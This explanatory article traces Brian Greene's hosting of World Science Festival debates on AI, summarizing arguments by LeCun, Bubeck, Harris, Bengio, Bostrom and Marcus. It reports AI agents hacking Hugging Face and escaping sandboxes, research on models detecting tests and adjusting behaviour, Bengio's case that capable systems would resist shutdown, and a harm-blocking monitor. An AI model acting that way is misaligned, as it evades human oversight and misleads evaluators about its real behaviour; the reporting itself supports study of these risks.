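# Brian Greene as host of public debates on AI minds and risk

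## Who is Brian Greene, and how did he come to host debates on AI?

Brian Greene is an American theoretical physicist at Columbia University and the author of four bestselling books on physics and cosmology. He is also the co-founder and chairman of the World Science Festival, a New York nonprofit that stages and records public conversations about science. Since at least 2023 he has moderated festival programs on artificial intelligence (AI). His guests have included people who build the technology and people who warn against it, and they have disagreed about what current systems can do, whether a machine could ever be conscious, and how much danger advanced AI poses to humanity.

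Greene also has his own opinions about machine minds. It helps to know what his job as moderator is and how he came to have it, because the questions he asks in that role and the titles producers give the videos are not statements of his opinions.

### From string theory to mind

Greene was already working on string theory when he took his doctorate at Oxford in 1987, according to Columbia University's *Brian Greene*. He then did postdoctoral research at Harvard with the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau. Han Yangmei (2026), in *知名物理学家布莱恩·格林清华开讲*, reported that Yau recalled this work when he introduced a public lecture by Greene at Tsinghua University in Beijing in September 2026. Yau said he had learned more from Greene than he had taught him. After some years at Cornell, Greene moved in 1996 to Columbia, where he is professor of physics and mathematics and directs the Center for Theoretical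 Physics.

String theorists propose that elementary particles are tiny vibrating strings. Their mathematics works only if space has more dimensions than the three we see. The extra ones would be curled up very small, in shapes called Calabi–Yau manifolds. Greene's best-known result is mirror symmetry, which he co-discovered. It shows that two of these shapes can differ in their geometry and still give rise to exactly the same physics. A physicist who cannot do a calculation on one shape can therefore sometimes do it on the other.

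Brian Greene is not an AI researcher. The *About His Work* section of his website lists his research fields as string theory, mathematical physics and cosmology. His standing in the debates he hosts comes mostly from his books.

The first three are mainly about physics. *The Elegant Universe* (1999) explains string theory, *The Fabric of the Cosmos* (2004) covers space and time, and *The Hidden Reality* (2011) discusses the idea that our universe may be one of many. *Until the End of Time* (2020) is much broader. It follows the universe from its beginning to its likely end and, according to the book's description on Greene's website, explores how life and mind emerged and how people who know they will die look for meaning in myth, religion, art and science. Its subject requires it to discuss consciousness, and it contains much of what Greene has to say about whether a machine could be conscious.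 The four books have together sold more than two million copies, according to the World Science Festival's *Brian Greene*.

His public role widened at about the same time. In 2017 Greene told Axios, for *Physicist Brian Greene wants to build our confidence in science*, that until recently he had never commented on anything outside relativity and quantum physics, and that he had begun to because he felt science was under siege. By 2026 audiences were asking him about AI even when he had lectured on something else. After the Tsinghua lecture, which was about entropy and the far future of the cosmos, the audience asked about dark energy, what came before the Big Bang, and how to understand AI as a form of intelligence.

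### The World Science Festival

The festival also helps explain how Greene came to host these debates. He founded it with Tracy Day, a former ABC News producer, after the two visited a science festival in Genoa in 2005 and saw the excitement in the streets. In an interview for Scientific American's *A Science Fête Project* (2008), Greene said they then recruited a board of scientific advisers, went to the presidents of New York's universities one by one, met the US president's science adviser, and spent most of their time raising money. The first festival ran from May 28 to June 1, 2008, with 46 events at 22 venues around the city.

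Day brought a method from television. Greene thought that putting scientists on a stage and letting them talk only sometimes works. Day's producers interview possible participants in depth beforehand, look for voices that go well together, find the story in the material, and help the scientists phrase their ideas for a general audience. They use film clips and other visual material to fill gaps. This probably makes for better evenings, but because the producers choose panelists partly for how well they go together, the balance of opinion on a festival panel is not a measure of the balance in the field.

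Day told the John Templeton Foundation that the standard staged event is a 90-minute program for people who know little about the subject. It starts with the basics, moves on to current research, and ends with what the science will do and what it means for the future. On an AI panel, the last part covers jobs, safety and consciousness, and guests have to speak about things they have not studied as well as things they have.

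Individuals, foundations, corporations and government fund the World Science Festival, according to its *Sponsors* page. The founding benefactors are the Simons Foundation, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the John Templeton Foundation. In 2023 the major supporters were the utility Con Edison, the telephone company Verizon, Ann Ziff and the Della Pietra Family Foundation. None of these is an AI developer, which is of some interest given who appears on stage, but they are only the largest donors.

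The John Templeton Foundation matters most for the AI programs because it has helped pay for both series they belong to. It is a private foundation that supports research and outreach on fundamental questions about life and the universe. For the older series, Big Ideas, one three-year Templeton grant funded seven programs a year on seven themes, including "Man and Machine". Seven "salons" a year ran alongside them, with more technical sessions for a graduate-level audience. The festival said the series was meant to connect scientific discoveries with large questions that cross into philosophy and theology.

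The John Templeton Foundation lists a grant of $3,787,552 for the newer series, Rethinking Reality, active from the first half of 2025, with Day and Greene as project leaders. According to the foundation's *Rethinking Reality*, the grant supports 60 live and digital conversations hosted by Greene and three stage productions over three years. The topics the project names at the outset include the origin of the universe, free will, the nature of consciousness and what it means to be human in an age of AI.

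The published descriptions of the grants include no role for Templeton in choosing guests, so it would be a stretch to infer that it decides what Greene asks. Still, a series with these aims was more likely to cover whether a machine can be conscious than, say, how much it costs to run one. Viewers who want engineering detail will often find too little of it in the programs.

### From the stage to the screen

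For its first decade or so, the festival was mainly an annual week of live events. The pandemic stopped those in New York, and programs moved online. When live events returned, the World Science Festival (2023) announced a long weekend from September 21 to 24, with Greene moderating throughout. "AI: Grappling with a New Kind of Intelligence", with Yann LeCun, Sébastien Bubeck and Tristan Harris, was listed first, ahead of six programs on physics and astronomy. The following spring, Greene guided seven more live programs at the festival. Three had artificial intelligence in their titles, one each on the arts, consciousness and fundamental science. Tickets for the fundamental science program cost between $29 and $99, according to the Gerald W. Lynch Theater's *Fundamental Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

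Most viewers pay nothing, since the festival releases recordings free on its website and on YouTube. According to the World Science Festival's *Past Events*, the 2023 AI program went online on November 24, two months after the live weekend. The festival now releases programs much more often than it did in 2021. It lists 6 premieres for that year, 20 for 2023, 42 for 2024 (including that spring's stage events) and 29 for 2025. In 2026 a new program has usually appeared every second Friday.

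A growing share of these programs are conversations between Greene and one guest, with no live audience. They include his April 2024 program with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, and programs in 2026 with the cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Marcelo Gleiser. If an AI researcher overstates a case in one of these conversations, only Greene can object, whereas a panel would include another expert who could.

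### AI at the festival before Greene took the chair

The World Science Festival had held panels on AI for years with moderators other than Greene. In June 2011 the journalist and comedian Faith Salie moderated *Man-Made Minds*, in which four researchers appeared with Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In 2018 the writer Tim Urban led a panel titled "Teach Your Robots Well: Will Self-taught Robots Be the End of Us?".

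"Making Room for Machines: Getting Ready for AGI" followed on Friday, May 31, 2019, according to both the World Science Festival's *Making Room for Machines* (2019) and the host theater. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Daniel Sieberg, a journalist and start-up founder, moderated. The panelists were LeCun, who then headed AI research at Facebook and had recently won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor; former world chess champion Garry Kasparov; roboticist Hod Lipson; and philosopher Shannon Vallor.

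The festival advertised the evening with the claim that once AGI existed, it might need "only seconds" to surpass people in every field. But according to *Artificial general intelligence is a Rorschach Test*, a press report of the event, most of the panelists doubted that AGI was anywhere near, and they disputed whether it was even a sensible goal for research. Kasparov objected that a program such as AlphaZero, which beats people at chess and Go, works inside a closed system with fixed rules, but the world is not such a system.

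The free recording has had more than a million views, according to the World Science Festival. It runs about 63 minutes, but the event was scheduled for 90, so online viewers may not hear everything the theater audience heard.

### The vocabulary of the debates

Much of the vocabulary of Greene's guests was already in use in 2018, and the transcript in the World Science Festival's *Teach Your Robots Well* is a fairly easy introduction to it.

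LeCun described a *world model* there as an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. He gave the example of infants watching an object float in mid-air. Infants under six months are not surprised, but after about eight months they stare, because they have learned from watching that things fall. LeCun said that nobody knew how to get machines to learn such models by observation, and that truly intelligent machines would not be possible until somebody did.

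Urban also played the panel a short film, *Sunspring*, as proof of how far AI had to go. It was written by a program trained on thousands of screenplays, and its dialogue is mostly grammatical but makes almost no sense. Within five years, *large language models* had made that demonstration look very dated. A large language model is an AI system that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions, write and carry out tasks. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Greene's guests disagree about whether such a system has a world model, or needs one.

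A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims that its designers or users intend. According to Orbiter's *Will Robots Rule the World?*, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also does AI research, described it to the 2018 audience as learning to make machines "line up with and understand our goals". An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and some researchers think a misaligned superintelligence would be one. LeCun replied that if a superintelligent system went rogue, people could build a specialized AI solely to destroy it, and the specialist would win every time. He was speculating, and his argument assumes that the defending system would do what its makers want, which itself requires alignment.

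The last two terms come from philosophy. *Physicalism* is the view that everything that exists, including minds, is physical. Tegmark argued from this view on the same stage. He said he is made of the same kinds of particles as his food and his laptop, just arranged differently, so he sees no reason why intelligence or creativity should require flesh. He called the opposite view "carbon chauvinism".

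Lipson went further in a film that opened the evening, predicting that AI systems would gradually come to feel once they began to model themselves. This prediction raises the *hard problem of consciousness*, the question of why physical processes are accompanied by inner experience. A physicalist can agree with everything Tegmark said and still not know why a machine that models itself should feel anything.

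### What a physicist can do in the moderator's chair

A physicist is reasonably well placed for that last group of questions. Physicists study what the laws of nature permit, and the claim that no machine could think because of what machines are made of is partly a claim about those laws. Greene can press a guest on it as an equal. He also has no theory of AI to defend, and he is practiced at explaining hard ideas. He told Scientific American that an audience may need five or six explanations of the same thing, because different explanations work for different people.

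His background helps him much less with disputes inside the field. Suppose one guest says that a language model solved a problem by reasoning, and another replies that the answer was in its training data. Settling this requires knowing how the test worked and what the model was trained on. Greene can get both guests to state their positions clearly and ask what evidence would change their minds, but he lacks the AI research experience to judge who is right. The same is true of estimates of catastrophic risk, which even specialists have no agreed method for producing.

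The conventions of the stage also limit Greene, and he described one of them in 2008 when explaining why the festival had schoolchildren interview famous scientists. He said that a seasoned interviewer may ask one follow-up question but rarely a third or a sixth, because decorum requires moving on, while children who have not understood keep asking. Greene is now the seasoned interviewer, with about an hour to fill and a guest who has done him a favor by coming. When he moves on without challenging a claim about AI, that is weak evidence that he believes it.

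## What did LeCun, Bubeck and Harris argue on Greene's stage in 2023?

Greene moderated "AI: Grappling with a New Kind of Intelligence" in New York on September 21, 2023, about ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had three guests. LeCun was still chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook. Sébastien Bubeck managed research at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and had tested OpenAI's model GPT-4 before its release. Tristan Harris, once a design ethicist at Google, ran the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that, according to World Science Festival's *AI*, aims to align technology with humanity's best interests.

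Greene introduced LeCun about 7 minutes into the recording, Bubeck after 37 and Harris after 71, according to the chapter list of World Science Festival's *AI* (2023). The audience heard more than an hour on how the technology works before Harris came on to warn about it. The last 43 minutes covered Harris's case, the replies to it and the closing forecasts. The recording probably omits little, since it runs for nearly two hours and Gerald W. Lynch Theater's *AI* (2023) lists the event as scheduled from 7:00 to 8:30 pm.

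A viewer's time-stamped summary under the video is useful for the order of topics, but it often omits who was speaking and writes Euclid as "Yuk". The guests' own interviews and writings are a better guide to what they believed.

The festival titled a seven-minute segment of LeCun's part "Creating the AI Brian Greene". According to the viewer's summary, LeCun spent most of it on the limits of current systems, arguing that skill with language is not the same as intelligence.

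### Why LeCun thought fluent language was not enough

A large language model calculates a probability for every word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This works well for language because the number of possible words is finite. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said he was surprised that such a simple kind of prediction worked so well for text.

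LeCun objects that this procedure involves no planning. A person who plans imagines several courses of action, works out where each would lead and rejects the bad ones. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he told Manyika. The model produces a plausible next word without comparing where different sequences would lead. It can write out a plan if its training text contained similar plans, but LeCun expects it to fail in a really new situation.

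He also thought text is a poor source of common sense. "Existing systems don't understand the world as well as a housecat," he said in a lecture that Columbia Engineering reported. In his slides for a Harvard talk (LeCun, 2024), he wrote that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and a 10-year-old learns to load a dishwasher in minutes, while no robot could do the same at the time.

LeCun attributes the difference partly to the quantity of data. According to the slides, a language model's training text is about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. He told the New York Academy of Sciences that the senses deliver about 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, a child takes in as many bytes as the whole training text in under 12 days. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of those bytes carry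 little new information, and people born blind acquire common sense on far less data.

### The machine LeCun wanted to build

LeCun's alternative is a system that has an objective and works out how to reach it, such as a robot that has to put a plate in a dishwasher.

1. A perception module turns the camera images into an estimate of the current state of the world, *s*: where the plate is, and whether the door is open.
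2. A world model takes that state and a possible action, *a*, and predicts the state that would follow.
3. A cost function gives each predicted end state a number. A plate in the rack scores low, and a broken plate scores high.
4. A planner searches through sequences of actions for the one with the lowest predicted cost. The robot takes the first step, looks again and repeats the process.

According to the viewer's summary, the design also includes a "configurator" that sets up the other parts for each task. LeCun apparently linked emotion to this design too, describing fear as the prediction of a bad outcome.

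Most of the difficulty lies in the world model. LeCun wants machines to learn it from video, as infants learn by watching, but the method that works for text doesn't work for video. A program can assign a probability to every word in a vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video, which contains many unpredictable details, such as the flicker of each leaf.

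LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each stretch of video into an abstract description. A second network, the predictor, uses the description of an earlier stretch to predict the description of a later one. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the prediction error, so the encoder learns to leave out details that the predictor cannot predict. LeCun compares this to the gas law *PV* = *nRT*, which gives the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

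Such a system can easily make correct predictions without learning anything if its encoder gives every video the same description. Researchers call this collapse, and LeCun names preventing it as the main technical difficulty.

According to the viewer's summary, LeCun told Greene's audience that systems with objectives and world models would replace language models within five years. He had made nearly the same prediction in June 2023, in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site. He called current language models "intrinsically unsafe" in that interview and said he had a potential solution, but that nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works".

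### Bubeck's poem and unicorn

Bubeck's part was largely a demonstration. He showed a poem in which GPT-4 proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof itself is Euclid's and takes three lines:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many primes, *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*.
2. Multiply them all and add 1 to get *N*. Dividing *N* by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1.
3. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so *N* has one, and it is not on the list. The list was therefore incomplete.

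*N* need not be prime. For the first six primes it is 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither factor is one of those six primes. A poet who skips that point gets the proof slightly wrong, so the task demands some care. But GPT-4 added only the verse, since Euclid's argument is in thousands of textbooks.

Bubeck's unicorn is better evidence. He asked GPT-4 to draw one by writing code in a little-used graphics language, and the result was crude but recognizable. He and his colleagues at Microsoft had published the example in March 2023 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had an early, text-only version of GPT-4 and did not know what was in its training data. Because that data might have included the answers to standard tests, they invented unusual tasks in mathematics, coding, law and other fields, and judged many of the answers by eye. For the unicorn, they altered the drawing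 code, deleted the part that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back. It placed the horn on the head, so it had in some sense worked out which shapes made up the head.

Bubeck inferred that GPT-4 could reason. According to the viewer's summary, this surprised him because he had doubted that this type of network could do so much. He apparently agreed with LeCun that GPT-4 could not really plan. The *Sparks* paper illustrates this weakness with an arithmetic test. The researchers asked GPT-4 to multiply two pairs of single-digit numbers and add the results. It was right only 58% of the time when it answered at once, but always right when they told it to write out the steps first, even with numbers up to 40.

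The obvious objection to the demonstrations is that GPT-4 retrieves and adapts material from its enormous training data, and fails when the data contains nothing similar. The viewer's summary records this objection during Bubeck's part, without a speaker's name. LeCun certainly holds this view. He told Manyika that a system can look brilliant and then suddenly "totally stupid" because nobody trained it on a particular version of a question.

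That reply is a fair answer to the poem but a weaker one to the unicorn. "Adaptation" can also cover almost anything, including most of what mathematicians do, so the reply is testable only if it predicts some task that language models won't be able to do.

### What has happened to planning since

Open problems in mathematics are a good test because nobody can retrieve a solution that does not exist. Bubeck now leads mathematics research at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* (Loupia, 2026). In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August. In October the company released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a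 model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted complete computer-checkable proofs for 42% of them in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

The most famous result is from September, when OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to answer for generations. It tests the retrieval argument less cleanly than the other results do. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician, accused OpenAI of producing its proof after learning of his own project. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The proof is also 166 pages long and very hard to read. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any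 human understanding from it.

Together, these results rule out retrieval in any ordinary sense. They also make it hard to maintain that systems built on language models cannot complete a long argument. Less welcome evidence comes from agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, with no person directing them, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each step in an intrusion like that depends on the last.

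In his defense, LeCun distinguishes a pure language model from newer systems that generate many lines of reasoning and use a second network to choose the best. He accepts that those systems search, and points out that mathematics and programming suit them because a computer can check a proof or run a program to determine whether the system has succeeded. Much of ordinary life has no such automatic check. LeCun may have been right that predicting the next word is not enough by itself. But in 2023 he expected developers to abandon language models, and they instead made considerable progress by adding search and further training to them.

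LeCun's 2023 forecast has until 2028 to come true, but that looks unlikely, since language models still run the popular chatbots. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2025, he expected a new type of architecture to emerge within three to five years, which moves the date to as late as 2030. In April 2026 he made a different and much more cautious prediction, telling Brown University (2026) that within five years people might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

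World-model research has become a serious field. LeCun left Meta in late 2025. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he left after the company drew its research lab into work on short-term goals and discussed restricting publications. His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to build world models. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes other computer scientists who see world models as the next frontier.

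Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* points to V-JEPA 2, a system that Meta researchers described in June 2025. After training on more than a million hours of video and then less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in a laboratory new to it. LeCun described this kind of planning to Greene's audience, though V-JEPA 2's tasks were very short. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), new work from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported JEPA's aim but also showed that current models remain brittle.

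### Harris's argument from incentives

Harris's argument was about the companies and did not depend on whether GPT-4 could plan. He began with social media. According to the viewer's summary, one of his examples was Facebook's group recommendations. Facebook wanted people to spend more time on the site, and the recommendations led some of them into extremist groups, against the company's policy.

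Harris has since explained his reasoning at greater length. He thinks people who say nobody can know where a technology will lead should look at what companies earn money from, rather than at what is possible. Social media companies earned money from attention, so in his view one could predict that their products would become addictive and divisive.

The prize is larger with AI. In a November 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Harris said that companies and countries believe whoever first automates intelligence will gain an economic, scientific and military lead over everyone else. They consider job losses and security flaws minor compared with losing that race, so even a worried executive keeps going for fear that a less scrupulous rival will win.

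No company can therefore safely slow down alone, which is why Harris wants rules that bind all of them. The panel discussed the six-month pause that an open letter had proposed that spring. In an April 2026 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harris also argued for caution on the grounds that AI's benefits do not prevent its harms, which can destroy those benefits. For example, a new cancer drug would not protect people from an engineered plague, and a bad enough plague would leave nobody to use the drug.

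The weak point in Harris's argument about AI is his use of social media as a precedent. He says that everything he and his colleagues predicted about social media came true. He is judging his own record, and researchers still dispute how much of the rise in teenage anxiety or political division social media caused. His argument about AI could be right even if those predictions were wrong, but he relies heavily on them.

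### LeCun's replies

One reply, most likely LeCun's, addressed that weak point by arguing that people have always blamed new technology for social problems and that political polarization began before social media. If so, Facebook was not the original cause. This corrects an exaggeration but doesn't refute the argument from incentives. Facebook could still have made things worse, and the history of polarization has no bearing on the example of the recommended groups, where a company pursued engagement and got a result it had forbidden.

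The guests also argued about open release, which means publishing a model for anyone to download, run and alter. Meta had released its language model Llama 2 this way two months earlier, after weekly debates among its leaders. Harris argues that a published model reaches people who want to do harm, and one viewer recalled an example about the nerve agent sarin. LeCun fears the concentration of power in a few companies' private systems, which he called "a much bigger danger than everything else" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

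This argument has merit, and Harris, who distrusts the same companies, should take it seriously. It is a reason to accept the risk of misuse, but it doesn't reduce that risk. On misuse, LeCun told The Hub that good people outnumber bad ones, are better funded, and will have the more powerful AI. His example was removing terrorist propaganda from a website, and the argument works there. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, where one success may be enough and defenders would need to stop every attempt. A company also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

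LeCun's best-known reply is that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. He says humans seek dominance because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies. He argues that orangutans are intelligent but have no such desire, and that engineers can leave it out of machines. This is a good answer to the film plot in which a clever computer decides to rule the world.

Serious accounts of existential risk do not depend on machines wanting to rule people. Max Tegmark gave the usual version in the same series of Hub interviews. People have driven other species to extinction mostly while pursuing something else, such as money from cleared rainforest, and a powerful system with a badly chosen goal could harm people in the same way. The race Harris described does not depend on machines wanting to rule either, because it is between human beings, and nobody disputes that humans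 wish to dominate.

LeCun and Harris differ most over whether people would stop building advanced AI if it proved unsafe. LeCun told The Hub that if engineers found they could not make it safe, "we're just not going to build it". He compared it to the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which governments and companies gave up as too dangerous. Harris's main argument is that competition makes such restraint unlikely.

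Events in 2026 have given Harris considerable support. In July, AI company workers called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea of pacing development, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. In September, Harris said in *Former Google employee & nonprofit co-founder adds to growing calls* (2026) that there were 1,300 signatories. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that President Trump rejected a slowdown that same month, citing the AI race and saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

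Harris is less convincing when he explains why some experts are not worried. In the April 2026 conversation, after the host named LeCun as an example, Harris said he thought some of these people were lying and others could not question what their salaries depended on. This explanation fits LeCun poorly, because he had already left Meta by then and his opinion of the danger had not changed. He now has a commercial interest in persuading people that language models are a dead end, but playing down the risk of extinction does little to serve that interest.

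LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the intrusions by AI agents did not worry him either. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and had escaped because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". This is consistent with his claim that machines have no wish to dominate, but less so with his 2023 reassurance to The Hub that developers would keep early systems in a sandbox and make them smarter step by step. He was also counting on the industry to replace language models with something more controllable, which it has not yet done.

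## What have Greene's later guests said about AI risk, reasoning and experience?

Greene interviewed Yoshua Bengio online on April 19, 2024. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, but he lacks LeCun's confidence that engineers will keep advanced AI safe. World Science Festival's *Why a Forefather of AI Fears the Future* (2024) describes the conversation in one sentence, which mentions "humanity's possible futures" but not Bengio's reasons. He had published those a year earlier in the essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023).

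Bengio starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle be as intelligent as a person. A computer that learned as well as a person would then overtake people, because it could read far more and copy what it learned to thousands of other machines. Almost any goal would give such a system a reason to gain resources and stop people from switching it off, even if dominating people was not one of its goals. Bengio also fears that someone will deliberately give a powerful system destructive goals.

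In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build what he calls a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true but would have no goals of its own. When an AI agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI could estimate the probability of serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high. Like LeCun, Bengio wants to replace today's systems, but LeCun's replacement would have well-chosen objectives. Nobody has yet shown that a very capable predictor can work without goals. Harris's problem also remains, because a company racing its rivals may not want the safeguard.

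Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, was a guest on the World Science Festival's *Intelligent Thinking about Artificial Intelligence*. The festival's description gives no date and mentions only "revolutionary proposals" for safeguarding AI. Lanier's best-known proposal, which he described in the New Yorker in 2023, is "data dignity", under which developers would trace what a model produces to the people whose work influenced it most, then credit and pay them. Tracing would also help explain bad results. But it is hard when billions of examples each contribute a little, and it would do little about an agent that pursues a harmful goal.

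Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, fears AI systems even though he considers them unintelligent. In May 2026 he told Greene that the danger comes from how much power people are giving unreliable systems. His greatest worry was accidental nuclear war. An AI system might choose the wrong military target, or false stories might lead one country to blame another for an attack on its power grid. This argument doesn't depend on his views about reasoning.

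### Bostrom on tests that models recognize

Greene's guest on April 17, 2026, was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* and former director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024. According to the program description in World Science Festival's *Artificial Utopia?* (2026), Bostrom discussed research showing that leading AI systems can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behavior.

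Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks. It recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at its usual rate in the rest. Testers will measure a rate of 1%, a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind will only make this wrong estimate more precise.

Models could already recognize many tests in 2025. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. They measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, the best model scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, concluded that this ability had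 become more common and had made pre-release testing harder.

A model that recognizes a test might behave better without trying to cheat, because the situation resembles examples of good behavior in its training. Either way, the test no longer predicts how it will behave in use, so the reason hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release the model.

### Life in a "solved world"

Greene and Bostrom also discussed what would happen if everything went well. In the "solved world" of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), machines do all the necessary work better than people can. Most human effort is a means to something else, such as earning money or keeping fit, and would lose its point. Bostrom answers that people could still enjoy activities for their own sake, and that some purposes depend on a particular person, such as keeping a promise to a friend who wants you to keep it yourself.

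Greene asked Marcus the same question a month later. Marcus expected machines to "crush" employment eventually, though not soon, and thought people would then have to find meaning in art and other unpaid activities. He had seen something like this at Burning Man, a desert festival where people give things away, though it lasts only a week. He was more worried about who would own the wealth. In his worst case, three people would own all of it, along with the beachfront property, which would stay scarce even if food and energy were nearly free.

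### Marcus on why scaling is not enough

The program with Marcus went online on May 15, 2026. According to the transcript in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, Greene opened with four yes-or-no questions. The first was whether scaling, which means using more data and computing power, was reaching its limit. Marcus said developers were already moving away from scaling.

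Marcus's argument goes back to an experiment he published in 1998. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, and every number in the training set ended in the same digit. The networks could copy new numbers with that ending but failed on numbers that ended in the other digit. A person would have grasped the rule "copy what you see", but the networks had learned only what worked near their examples, because nothing in training had required the last digit to change. Marcus thinks large language models have the same weakness and that their enormous training data hides it.

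For newer evidence, Marcus cited an experiment by Apple researchers with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, and then move the others on top of it. A child who understands this can go from seven disks to eight. Marcus said that language models could solve the puzzle with seven disks but failed with eight.

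This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Solving the puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so going from seven disks to eight raises the number from 127 to 255, and someone who knows the rule can still make a mistake in a list that long. Marcus also limited his claim to a model that isn't allowed to write code. A short program solves the puzzle for any number of disks, and current models can easily write one.

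Marcus excludes code because he thinks a proper design needs it alongside neural networks. Neural networks are good at recognizing patterns, while *symbolic* methods, such as explicit rules, variables and loops, are good at abstraction. He has argued for decades that AI needs both. He told Greene that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the most impressive thing he had seen, and he considered it a combination of the two. His position on language models is close to LeCun's, but he proposes a different remedy.

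Greene pressed Marcus harder on this point than on any other. He and some colleagues had finished a physics paper about universes with extra dimensions, some of which have no consistent difference between left and right. Before releasing it, Greene gave ChatGPT the problem and the sort of guidance he would give a graduate student. It got most of the way to the answer in about half an hour. Greene said he felt he had "my best graduate student right here in this box", and asked how this could be consistent with what Marcus was saying.

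Marcus replied that Greene had been guiding the AI. That is a fair objection, since Greene already knew the answer and his hints may have ruled out wrong approaches. Marcus added that he had not seen many good results in which AI made discoveries by itself.

Greene also raised the International Math Olympiad, where AI systems had reached gold-medal standard. Marcus suspected developers were using proof-checking software to generate training examples and check solutions. Like LeCun, he doubted this would carry over to most of life, such as judgments about a war or a new product, because "very few things in life are formally provable".

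### What the mathematics of 2026 did to the argument

Marcus's remark about new discoveries soon went out of date. In October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the computer scientist Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for a large class of optimization problems, finding even slightly better approximations than today's methods give is as hard as finding exact answers. In November Anthropic published a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

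Unlike Greene in his test, nobody in these cases already knew the answer. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The human authors checked and simplified the work.

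Marcus had also told Greene that language models rarely combine ideas that nobody has thought to combine. Greene doubted that this separated them from people, since general relativity also combined existing geometry with existing physics in a new way. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, found that the AI proof used a completely new code with a strange recursive construction. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes a message in which she called it "alien craziness". Such a proof would be hard to describe as staying close to the training data.

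These results are in mathematics, so they don't refute Marcus's point about war and new products. They also don't settle the argument about scaling, because they don't show how much larger networks contributed and how much search, tools and extra training did.

### Hard for today's models, or hard for any computer

Greene interviewed Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, in October 2024 about quantum computing and AI, and again for a program, released by November 2026, about problems that may lie beyond AI. Aaronson studies the difference between problems that this year's AI can't solve but next year's may find easy, and problems that no computer could solve, however intelligent its program. He also spent two years as a guest researcher at OpenAI working on AI safety, according to World Science Festival's *Scott Aaronson*.

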